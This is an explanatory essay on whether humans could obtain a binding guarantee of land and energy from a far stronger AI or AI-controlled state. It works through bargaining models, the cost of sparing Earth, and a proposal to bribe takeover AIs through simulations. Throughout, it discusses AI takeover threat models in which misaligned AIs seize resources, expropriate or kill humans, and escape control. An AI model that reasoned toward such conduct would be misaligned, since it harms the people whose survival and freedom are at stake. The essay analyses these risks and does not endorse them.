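# Could Humans Secure a Binding Guarantee over Resources after Advanced AI?

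## What a binding guarantee over resources would have to do

A guarantee over resources is an arrangement that reserves land, energy or other wealth for humans and holds even when a stronger party would gain by breaking it. The idea has supporters because AI may take over most of the work and most of the fighting that now make humans worth bargaining with. A guarantee concerns the terms of peace between humans and AI. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that earlier writing on bargaining between the two mostly asked whether they would fight.

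Suppose humans and some far stronger party, the promisor, agree that humans keep the Earth and one thousandth of the Sun's output, and that the promisor may use everything else in the solar system. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the part of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth at less than a billionth, so the human share is generous by present standards, at more than a million times the sunlight humans live on now. Both sides keep to the deal at first. A century later, the promisor has collectors all round the Sun, and no human soldier or engineer affects what it can do. It could take both the Earth and the thousandth at no risk, and would gain by doing so, if only a little. A binding guarantee would have to ensure that humans still keep their share in that situation.

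The promisor here holds what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 might not win it today, and that the power to destroy everyone may be far from enough to rule them. Some doubt that anyone will gain such a lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that very advanced AI might dominate rivals who have today's systems but not rivals one step behind, who can also steal the leading model.

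Such a lead would most likely come from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They suggest superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

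### The parts of a guarantee

Besides a promisor and some protected resources, a guarantee needs beneficiaries, an enforcer and a remedy for breach.

The "humans" who benefit could be everyone alive at the signing, those people and their descendants, or only the governments that sign. Beneficiaries can also lose their share without anyone breaching the guarantee. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums during hyperinflation. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) cites this episode as a warning about claims to future resources. The essay *on owning galaxies* goes further, claiming that an advanced AI could surely find some legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. A guarantee may therefore have to restrict what its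 own beneficiaries can sell. Forethought suggests a possible cap, such as 10%, on how much of a future claim anyone may stake in early deals.

The enforcer is whoever or whatever makes breaking the guarantee impossible or not worthwhile, and the remedy is what the enforcer does about a breach. The economist Henry Thompson works through a simple version in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An AI that cares nothing for people wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can take the zinc back and punish the AI with fines, caps on its electricity and computing power, or the loss of a bond it posted for good behaviour. The AI will buy if punishment would leave it worse off than paying and humans would really punish it. Humans will punish only if the theft hurts them more than punishing the AI does. If they lose 5 units from a theft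 and would lose 8 by imposing a sanction, they let the theft go.

Even while humans are strong, the party that made the guarantee could take the humans' share a little at a time, in amounts too small to be worth a fight. After a century, humans have no way left to punish a breach, so the remedy has to work without human enforcement.

The Soviet Union built something of this kind in Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer order one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the threat deterred because it was automatic, but that this also would have left little chance of calling it off. Likewise, a guarantee strong enough to hold after the promisor changed its mind would also keep any mistake in its terms in force.

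Hammond and colleagues say an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that backing out is impossible or would leave it much worse off, and that the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. But a superintelligence might be very good at making others believe its promises, so belief is a weak test. It's safer to reserve "credible commitment" for a promise that others have good reason to expect the promisor to keep. Without one, the parties face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia, which could not bind itself to future restraint, helped cause the First World War.

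### Who makes the promise

Rendall and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of a race to superintelligence. A state could use AI to dominate the others, or an AI could escape control and become the dominant party itself. The guarantee could come from such a state, from such an AI, or from a whole society of AIs.

If one AI is dominant, much depends on its alignment, the degree to which its goals include what humans want. Mohseni models alignment as a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, the AI hands over resources only in exchange for something it needs, and at 1, it cares only about how humans fare. The values in between depend on the units chosen, so "0.9 aligned" means little by itself. No outsider can hold a dominant AI to a promise, so any binding constraint must either be part of the AI itself or have been set up before it became dominant and still be impossible for it to remove.

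A society of many AIs would at least contain possible enforcers of a guarantee. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs that hold property under the same law as people have a reason not to undermine that law by expropriating humans (taking their property without consent or adequate compensation), since any of them might be next. *On owning galaxies* accepts that AIs might respect one another's property but denies that humans would be parties to the arrangement. The disagreement is therefore about whether AIs could exclude humans from the law's protection and trust that it would still protect every AI. If they could, fear of being next would no longer deter them from expropriating humans.

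Competition might restrain AIs even without a promise. In another of Thompson's games, humans can move part of their production from one AI's area to a rival's, and a patient AI takes less so that they stay. But this fails if the AIs collude or if humans can't leave. And a promise from one AI doesn't bind the others, or AIs that arrive later.

The guarantee would also have to bind people or states that control obedient AI. Such an AI may be perfectly aligned, but only with its controllers, in which case Mohseni's weight measures how much they care about everyone else. *On owning galaxies* asks whether a chief executive with an AI loyal to him personally would step down because the board had the legal right to remove him. A commenter on the essay objects that he would first need the company's alignment staff to cooperate without anyone else in the company or the government noticing. That seems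 right before such an AI exists, but much less reassuring once he has one.

A guarantee between states raises a different problem, because no higher power can enforce it. Forethought imagines the United States and China agreeing on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise prevail. Once one side becomes confident that it could take nearly everything, it has a strong reason to defect. Such a treaty would also make its promises to the two governments, so their citizens would need a second guarantee from their own rulers.

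### Goodwill, gifts and promises that pay

Humans could keep their share for a long time without a guarantee. An AI or a ruler who cared about people might choose to leave them the Earth, but only for as long as the caring lasted. A company might pay everyone alive a yearly dividend from its AI profits until it decided to stop.

The arrangement easiest to mistake for a guarantee is a promise that the promisor keeps because keeping it pays. Thompson's model of a single all-powerful AI shows how sturdy this can look. The AI can seize everything humans have or can tax them year after year. Say seizure brings it 100 units in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, because ruined people produce little, while a tax brings in a steady 30. Thompson's condition for taxing is

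δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the first haul, s the yearly take after it, T the tax, and δ the value the AI puts on a unit next year relative to a unit now. With these numbers 90δ has to reach 70, so an AI with δ above about 0.78 will tax. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient.

If robots work the seized land and bring in 40 a year instead of 10, the condition becomes 60δ ≥ 70. No δ below 1 can meet it, so even the most patient AI seizes the land. Thompson expects the first set of numbers because of comparative advantage. An AI with better uses for its computing power may gain more by leaving the zinc to people. That may be right, but it depends on relative costs, which can change, and in the opening case a century of growth has changed them.

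Mohseni doubts that a guarantee can be cleanly separated from goodwill. If a law still binds an AI after humans have lost all leverage, its enforcer is either another AI, whose care for humans now matters, or a constraint inside the AI that made the promise, which is itself a form of alignment. This is a serious objection to the hope that a contract could replace solving the alignment problem. A contract could still be useful, though, because its enforcer only has to care about the terms of one agreement, and that may well be easier to build and check than an AI that cares about everything humans value.

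### Three ways to define the share

In the opening case, the Earth is a territory. The thousandth of the Sun's output is in practice a fixed quantity of energy, even though it is stated as a share, because the Sun's output hardly changes over any period the parties would plan for. If the promisor later collects energy from a thousand similar stars, the human share of all the energy in use falls from a thousandth to a millionth without any breach of the agreement.

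Suppose the world's resources yield 100 units a year, of which humans hold 10, and the total then grows a thousandfold to 100,000. The table shows the human share after that growth, depending on where the growth came from.

| What humans hold | Growth from new places only | Growth from better technology everywhere | A hundred times the places, ten times the yield of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A territory that yields 10 today | 10 (0.01%) | 10,000 (10%) | 100 (0.1%) |
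| A fixed quantity of 10 | 10 (0.01%) | 10 (0.01%) | 10 (0.01%) |
| 10% of the total | 10,000 (10%) | 10,000 (10%) | 10,000 (10%) |

The territory keeps pace only with growth that happens inside it, and only if humans get the better technology too. A percentage guarantee has to be a standing claim on the total, which is different from starting with 10% and investing it. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes, but Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world considers what happens if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets bigger. Applying its equation to economies of 90 and 10 units that don't trade gives the smaller one about 11 units when the total reaches 100,000, so its share falls from 10% to about one part in 9,000. Forethought thinks trade and copied technology would reduce this effect, perhaps a great deal.

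A percentage is also the hardest share to police, because checking it requires knowing the total, and the promisor keeps the records. The guarantee must also define what the total includes. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that goods and services are the wrong measure for a superintelligence, whose only long-run limits are available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Ten per cent of everything sold could be very little if the promisor stopped selling things. Policing a fixed quantity of energy requires only a meter, and policing a territory requires only a border, although solar collectors placed between the Earth and the Sun could darken the territory without crossing its border.

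The definitions also differ in how much the promisor would gain by breaking its promise. After the thousandfold growth, it would gain 10,000 units a year by breaking a 10% promise, but only 10 by breaking the fixed one. So the percentage promise, which serves humans best, also most needs an enforcer. A small share isn't necessarily safe, though. As Mohseni concedes, growth lets an AI satisfy humans with a small fraction of its resources, but it gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to do so. A floor of land and energy with a modest percentage on top might be a sensible compromise, though it's doubtful that anyone would be in a position to ask for it.

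A binding guarantee over resources raises three questions. The first is whether humans can obtain the promise at all, presumably while they still have something the promisor wants or fears. The second is who could bind everyone to it, including AIs that don't yet exist when the parties sign. The third is who would act for humans, who have never signed anything as a single party.

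## How small a share would suffice, and whether AI would leave it unasked

Whether humans can obtain a promise depends partly on how much the promisor would have to give up to keep it. Some writers think the amount is so small that an AI with its own goals would, after taking over, leave humans enough to live on even without a bargain. If they're right, a guarantee is much less urgent.

### What it would cost to leave humans the Earth

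By the time the Sun's light has travelled as far as the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of radius d, about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc of radius r, about 6,370 kilometres. The fraction it catches is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6,370 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. In principle people could survive on much less. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion bodies therefore need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The real need is far higher, because crops turn little of their light into food and people want more than food.

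The share needed is less comfortably small for land. At Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, the world's 8.3 billion people would take up 6.4 million square kilometres, which is 4.3% of all land, or 4.7% excluding Antarctica. The figure of "over 5%" that circulates in forum discussions is a little high for all land and a little low for habitable land, where the share is about 6%. Bangladesh's density already includes its farms, but most of the world lacks the soil of a river delta, so feeding everyone could take more land. Agriculture today occupies about a third of all land.

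So the share humans need would look large to an expanding AI at first and tiny later, as total resources grew. The AI would start on Earth, where its first mines, power plants and chip factories would need the same land and metals that people use. Humans now use nearly all the raw materials the world produces. If they kept using that amount while total output doubled every year, their share would fall from nearly everything to a thousandth after ten years and a billionth after thirty. An expanding AI would also want the early resources most, because whatever it invested in the first year would have grown a thousandfold by the eleventh. A ten-thousandth of what exists today is a much larger fraction than a billionth, but it would give humans only about 13,000 square kilometres of land, at nearly 500 times the population density of Bangladesh.

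For this reason, people who have tried to estimate how much an AI would lose by letting humans survive mostly measure it in delay. An AI that has to keep the Earth habitable builds its first factories more slowly, or on Mars, and reaches everything else later. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. That's one part in five billion of what an AI starting from Earth could ever reach, so a month's delay loses one part in sixty billion. If aliens are expanding towards us, the loss could be greater, perhaps one part in a hundred million a year.

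### The case that slight care would be enough

When sparing humans would take so small a share of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference can decide whether it does so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting animals, preserving landscapes and honouring gods that most people don't believe in. If an AI cared about people as much as people care about any of these, it would let us live.

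Christiano argues that an AI might care a little about humans even if its makers had failed to align it. Minds produced by messy processes tend to have many different preferences, and a little concern for whatever weaker beings happen to exist could easily be one of them. Evolution did not select humans for kindness to cows, yet he thinks we would collectively devote much more than a millionth of our resources to helping weak creatures get what they want. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for at least appearing kind. He sees little in that training that would remove a trace of kindness too small to affect performance, though he grants that long enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap might remove it.

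This argument rests on a single example, since humans are the only species of their kind anyone has observed, but it is still a reason not to be very confident that an AI's concern for people would be exactly zero. Greenblatt thinks misaligned AIs are "somewhat likely" to spend between a trillionth and a millionth of their resources on what existing humans want. A millionth of the Sun's output is more than two thousand times the light the Earth receives. A trillionth is only about 1/450 of that light. It could still supply around twenty times the energy humanity uses today, but people would have to live indoors without sunlight. Once an AI has spread to billions of galaxies, a trillionth of its resources comes to more than a billion stars.

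In the later notes, Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these give about a 70% chance that the motive exists and suffices. But people could also die in the takeover itself, and a few AIs might want to harm them. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of everyone alive to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions.

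Competition could stop an AI from acting on a small motive to spare humans. Suppose two AIs are racing to expand and each one's industry doubles every month. The AI that pauses for a month to spare humans ends up half the size of the one that doesn't. The pause barely reduces what AIs as a whole have in the long run, but it could make the kinder AI lose the race. Christiano regards fighting between powerful AIs as the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. Greenblatt adds that an AI may be impatient, and so mind a month's delay far more than it would if it cared only about the galaxies lost, or may never get round to so small a priority, as human organisations often don't.

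An AI that cares slightly about people might also be unwilling to give up even a small share of its resources for them. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for every human it kills and gains a thousand from every star it uses. Such an AI would give up at most eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. On Ord's figures, and assuming a hundred billion stars per galaxy, a year's delay would lose it 300 billion stars, so it would wait no more than fourteen minutes. Slight care saves people only if the AI values each additional star less than the last, or if it sets aside a fixed part of its resources for its minor concerns, as a person might give 1% to charity.

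### Why an indifferent AI would take the sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of $170 billion, roughly the fortune that the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had. Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he'd hardly miss it; he would have to want to. Similarly, an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have slightly less energy for everything else if it left a gap for the Earth, so it would have no reason to leave one unless it valued the Earth or something on it.

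Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could pay for the gap by trading with AI. According to the theory, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more of the buns, Sylvania makes more of the hot dogs, and they trade, they need only 25 and 45. This assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land. If Freedonia could seize the land and save more than one hour by farming it, it would gain more from seizure than from trade. Comparative advantage also did not protect horses when cars replaced them.

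The same reasoning applies to people who control obedient AI. Europeans who settled the Americas could have grown richer by trading with the people already there, and some surely cared at least a little about them, but the settlers still took most of the land. In fairness to Christiano, that land was worth much more to them than a billionth of their wealth. But the Earth is also worth much more than that to anyone in the first years of an industrial expansion.

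Yudkowsky also doubts that companies would build an AI content with a few gigawatts, because they pay for persistence. If OpenAI made a system that wandered off into the woods with a solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to serve it, since that could take the least effort.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, gives further reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Living things contain energy that an AI could burn to speed up its first projects, in addition to using the Sun. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, so a cautious AI would remove them. The second reason matters more for a weak AI than for a dominant one. A commenter replies that several AI guards for every living human would use much less than a trillionth of a mature AI civilisation's resources.

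The argument so far assumes an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and Christiano accepts that such an AI would kill us if it gained even slightly from doing so. He and Soares disagree about how likely an AI is to be that indifferent. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it gets smarter, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. But he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something a bit like humans, in which case he expects it to replace us with whatever it likes better. He suspects that humans who came across a young alien species would behave similarly, and would rather teach the aliens our idea of friendship than give them what they had asked for.

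An AI might be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on "people" but not on letting the existing ones live as they choose. This seems a more serious problem for Christiano's argument than the sunlight problem, because it remains however small the required share is. His best reply is that humans often try to work out what a cow or a dog wants for itself, even when it would be easier to breed something more convenient, though we have also bred many cows for our convenience.

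### Paying AIs that spare humans, by way of simulations

David Matolcsi proposed in 2024 that humans could give even an indifferent AI a reason to spare the Earth. Humans who had succeeded at alignment would reward it for doing so. They might live later in what looks like our own history, in a distant civilisation much like ours, or in another branch of history, if quantum mechanics means that history constantly splits. Versions of the idea go back to at least 2007, but Matolcsi's is unusually concrete.

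The successful humans now control a large part of the universe and have superintelligent AI to help them. They create many simulations of societies that are about to build AGI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is barely able to take over the world and hasn't yet improved itself much beyond that point. In some simulations an AI takes over, and the humans outside watch what it does next.

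To earn the reward, the AI must prevent the creation of other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then alter its code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people, and so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is simulated. If it complies, the humans outside the simulation reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people or starts testing whether it's in a simulation, those humans stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

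An AI that takes over in the real world can't rule out that it is being watched in a simulation. Suppose that out of every five civilisations like ours, one succeeds at alignment and four lose control of their AI, and that the successful one runs a single simulation. The four real AIs and the simulated one then face the same evidence, so each should put its chance of being in the simulation at 20%.

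| Where the AI is | Chance | If it spares humans | If it takes the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real world | 80% | Gives up 1 planet | Keeps that planet |
| A simulation | 20% | Gains 10 planets | Gains no planets |

Suppose an AI puts its chance of being simulated at 20%, and sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it isn't. It then gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 planets on average by sparing them. With these amounts, the bargain is worthwhile for any AI that puts its chance of being simulated above one in eleven. An AI that puts the chance at 5% would lose 0.45 planets on average and should take the Earth.

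Matolcsi recognises that an AI's real loss from sparing humans may be delay. If sparing them means waiting a month, an AI in the real world gives up about a quarter of a galaxy, and at 20% odds the reward would have to exceed a whole galaxy. He thinks the successful humans could give that much, since they would have billions of galaxies, and a small minority of these humans could provide it. The bargain would still be a bad one for anyone who counts only the total good in the universe, because it gives up many planets in one place to save one in another. Matolcsi wants it anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

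Running more simulations raises an AI's estimate of the chance that it is in one. With a hundred simulations, the estimate would be 100 in 104, or 96%. Soares objects that the extra simulations shouldn't change the AI's decision. An AI that cares about its total number of planets should compare the thousand handed out with the four given up, and it would respond the same way to a single simulation that gave a thousand. Matolcsi agrees for an ideally rational AI, but he isn't sure the first AI to take over will be one, and dividing the reward among many simulations takes few extra resources.

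Another critic suggests that an AI that had already won could cancel out the human simulations by running its own, which would reward young AIs for taking everything. Matolcsi has a good reply. The reward takes up most of the resources, and people who want to save lives will give up ten planets to protect one, but an AI that only cares how many planets it has will not make that trade.

### Whether anyone would pay

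Soares's main objection is that there may be hardly any successful humans to provide the resources. Being 20% confident that humanity will succeed doesn't mean that 20% of the branches of history starting from today end in success. Nearly all of them may succeed or nearly all may fail, and we don't know which. If averting failure required 75 quantum coin flips in a row to come up right, there would be about 4 × 10²² failed branches for every successful one. That's more than the number of stars the survivors could ever reach, so they couldn't give up even one star for each failed branch. Soares uses 75 to mark roughly the point at which there are too few stars, not as an estimate of our odds.

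Matolcsi replies that our rescuers could come from a branch that split from ours two hundred years ago rather than today, or from another species with similar worries. Soares answers that more distant relatives have many more doomed populations to choose from, and less reason to choose ours. Greenblatt proposes something like an insurance pool, in which every civilisation facing roughly our odds intends to rescue the others if it survives. Even if takeovers happen in most of them, he expects more than one in a thousand to survive, and he thinks that would be enough. Soares worries that the members would all fail together, as if everyone in a fire-insurance scheme lived on the same street. Neither can settle this, because it depends on how difficult alignment is and whether it's about equally difficult for everyone.

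The survivors would also have to know what to offer. Soares points out that one AI may want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors won't know which kind killed us. Matolcsi proposes that they simulate the creation of many AIs and give each one whatever it turns out to want. Each kind of AI would then receive rewards about as often as it arose in reality. Soares later accepted that simulators could choose the AIs well enough to make offers worth taking. But he thinks the scheme amounts to outsiders buying humans from an AI, which they could do more simply by finding the AI and trading with it. Other buyers might also want us for their own purposes, and he expects the result to be "weird rather than nice".

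Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory for many years, objects instead that nothing Matolcsi does today can bind the people who would have to give up the planets. Once they've survived, they no longer need rescuing, and ten planets will seem like a lot to give up for strangers whose AI has already won. Dai compares Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answers that an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. Dai replies that a rich person today hardly notices a hundred-millionth because he has run out of good uses for money, whereas future people who want to fill the universe with good lives might find a use for every planet.

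Another reader points out that the young AI also won't know whether the survivors will keep their side of the bargain, and might put the odds at even. In the five-civilisation example, that lowers its chance of being in a simulation from one in five to one in nine, and its average gain from 1.2 planets to about 0.2, so the bargain is still worthwhile, but only narrowly. Dai's objection seems to me the most damaging, because a guarantee is meant to solve exactly this kind of commitment problem, and Matolcsi has moved it from the AI to the humans.

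Matolcsi himself lists several ways the plan could fail. An AI might not take the idea of a simulation seriously, or might want something so terrible that no decent person would provide it. It might also kill many people while taking over, because winning the race matters far more to it than losing some of its ten planets.

### What a binding promise would add

A guarantee could specify what humans keep. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very small motive to preserve people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on a computer, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Someone who cared slightly might consider that kind. The guarantee could name the Earth's surface, its sunlight, and people's freedom to have children and to refuse scanning.

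An enforcer could also reduce what an AI would give up by sparing us. If it held every AI to the same restriction, including those that arrived later, none would lose ground to a rival by pausing for humans, and even a very weak preference for sparing us might be enough.

Matolcsi's plan needs binding promises from both the AI and the payers. As the AI expands across real galaxies, it becomes more certain that nobody is simulating anything on that scale, and its reason for sparing humans disappears. He therefore asks it to rewrite its own code before it expands. The possibility of a simulation only gives the AI a motive to make the promise, so the rewritten code has to enforce it. The payers would also need something to hold them to paying once they were safe.

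An AI that cares a little about people would be easier to persuade to accept such a restriction than one that doesn't, since it would be giving up less. But it would have to restrict itself in a way that its far more capable successors couldn't undo, and it would have to see some advantage in doing so while people still had something to offer.

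## What humans can bargain with, and how long it lasts

Humans' leverage is whatever they can withhold from the promisor, or the damage they can do to it, if there is no agreement. They have plenty today, because AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair. Bargaining theory, which studies how two parties divide the gains from cooperating, helps to work out what terms humans could get with this leverage and how those terms would change as it shrinks.

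### Why a peaceful deal can leave one side worse off

Suppose a village harvests 10 tonnes of grain a year and an armed band arrives. If they fight, the village ends up with 4 tonnes and the band with 3, and the other 3 burn. The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails, here 4 tonnes for the village and 3 for the band. The 3 tonnes they save by not fighting are the gains from agreement. Both sides do better than they would by fighting under any deal that gives the village more than 4 tonnes and the band more than 3.

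The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties would choose the deal with the largest product of their gains. If the village gets v tonnes and the band gets b, that product is (v − 4)(b − 3). It is largest when they split the saving equally, which gives the village 5.5 tonnes and the band 4.5. A later version of the theory gives more weight to a side that is, for example, more patient or quicker to commit itself. If the band has nine tenths of the weight, the village gets only 4.3 tonnes.

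The deal avoids deaths and burned grain, but it leaves the village with less than the 10 tonnes it had before the band came. Even if the band brings better ploughs, which raise the harvest to 16 tonnes while the two cooperate, an equal split of the gains leaves the village with 8.5. Mohseni calls what each side would have without the other its no-interaction baseline. Bargaining protects the 4 tonnes the village would have without a deal, but not its no-interaction baseline of 10.

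### Mohseni's model

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI with goals of its own divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The human payoff is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. The payoff rises quickly at first and then flattens, because the first land and energy people get matter most to them. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their baseline, b_H, is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can reach 0.63 with less. The share that gets them there, x_h, is 1/s. With s = 10, humans need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

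The AI's output towards its own goal, G(x), is κ(1 − x) if humans get enough to keep working, and θκ(1 − x) if they don't. Its payoff also includes whatever it cares about humans:

u_A(x) = (1 − α)G(x) + αu_H(x)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ (kappa) | The AI's capability: how much goal output it gets from a unit of resources |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going |
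| θ (theta) | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that remains without human help, from 0 to 1 |
| α (alpha) | The AI's alignment: the weight it puts on the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |
| δ (delta) | The fraction of their baseline that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ (gamma) | The damage humans can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources and full human help |
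| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

If bargaining fails, humans get (1 − δ)b_H, and the AI gets what it could produce alone minus the damage, γκ. Humans could end up with less than they had because of a war, or because the AI outbids them for land and energy.

### What an AI that doesn't care about humans would agree to

Suppose α is 0. If the AI reaches a deal that keeps people working, it produces κ(1 − x). Otherwise it takes all the resources, works at a fraction θ of its full productivity and suffers the damage, which leaves it with κθ − κγ. It prefers the deal if

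κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ), which means x < (1 − θ) + γ

Humans do better than before AI only if x is greater than x_h. So a deal can satisfy both sides only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

The share humans need must be smaller than the AI's dependence on them plus the cost they can impose on it. While the AI still relies on human workers, x̄ has to fit under the same ceiling. With s = 10, humans need 0.1:

| AI's independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (γ) | Ceiling on the human share | Enough for humans? |
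|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |

The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that becomes a thousand times more productive but still needs people for half of its output also has a thousand times more to lose, so it would accept the same terms. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires humans, as well as how capable AI is.

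Capability does matter for threats. If humans could destroy 2 units of the AI's output, that would be a fifth of what it could produce at κ = 10, but a fiftieth at κ = 100. Against a fully independent AI, humans who need a tenth of the resources would lose their leverage once κ passed 20, unless their power to do damage had grown too. Losing one industrial region would hurt an AI with factories on several planets much less than an AI that had only that region.

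Threats also create a worse relationship than trade does. An AI that needs nothing from people and gives them resources only to avoid sabotage would be better off if they had never existed, and it has a strong reason to look for a way to make sabotage impossible.

The condition shows only that a good enough deal exists, so humans may still get less than they need when it holds. Suppose the AI's independence is 0.5 and humans can do it no damage. Suppose also that humans would lose half of their baseline if talks failed, and that they need a share of 0.05 to keep working. The AI would accept any human share up to 0.5. With equal bargaining power, Nash's solution gives humans about 0.18 of the resources and a payoff of 0.84, compared with the old 0.63. If the AI has nine tenths of the bargaining power, humans get about 0.08 and a payoff of 0.53. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power,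 humans get only the 0.05 they need to keep working, and a payoff of 0.39.

Mohseni traces an illustrative path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all increase, along with what humans stand to lose. On this path humans need a third of the resources. They fall below their baseline when the AI's independence is only about 0.34, although a deal could still satisfy both sides until independence reaches 0.67. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A good enough deal existed in 62% of them, but an AI that didn't care about humans agreed to one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and aren't probabilities. Still, in the model humans can lose out well before AI can manage without them.

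How long the leverage lasts depends mostly on when θ approaches 1. For that to happen, AI would have to be able to do all the work humans do, and robots would have to be able to run the whole supply chain for computing, from the mines to the chip factories. Some economists expect new tasks for people to keep appearing, in which case θ might never approach 1. But the leverage can run out before θ reaches 1. If s = 10 and humans have no power to do damage, they need θ to stay below 0.9.

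### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ is 1 and γ is 0, only care can keep humans at their baseline. To leave them the share x_h, the AI gives up κx_h of goal output and gains a human payoff of b_H. It finds this worthwhile, compared with leaving them nothing, only if αb_H is greater than (1 − α)κx_h. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the alignment it needs:

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

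This holds regardless of how the two sides bargain or how much bargaining power each has. If the AI can dictate the terms, it needs to care more about humans, because it will increase their share only while the next unit of resources adds more to its payoff in human hands than in its own. At the share humans need, another unit is worth s/e to them, or about 3.7 when s = 10, so the required alignment is κ / (κ + 3.7).

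| AI's capability (κ) | Lower bound on alignment | Alignment needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The units are arbitrary, so the trend matters more than any single entry. As capability grows with s fixed, the AI needs to be almost perfectly aligned.

The table assumes that people get no better at using resources while AI gets a hundred times better. If people's efficiency, s, grows as fast as the AI's, κ, the requirement stops rising. When κ and s are both 10, humans need a tenth of the resources, and the AI gives up 1 unit of output to provide it. When both are 100, humans need a hundredth, and the AI still gives up 1 unit. The lower bound is 0.61 in both cases and stays there however far s and κ grow together.

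This helps explain why people disagree so much about whether slight care would save us. If humans needed only a billionth of all resources and κ was 100, the lower bound would be less than one part in six million, a trace of care that Paul Christiano thinks an AI might easily have. But if κ had also reached a billion, the bound would be back at 0.61. The bound depends on whether the AI's use for resources has grown faster than humans' need for them has shrunk.

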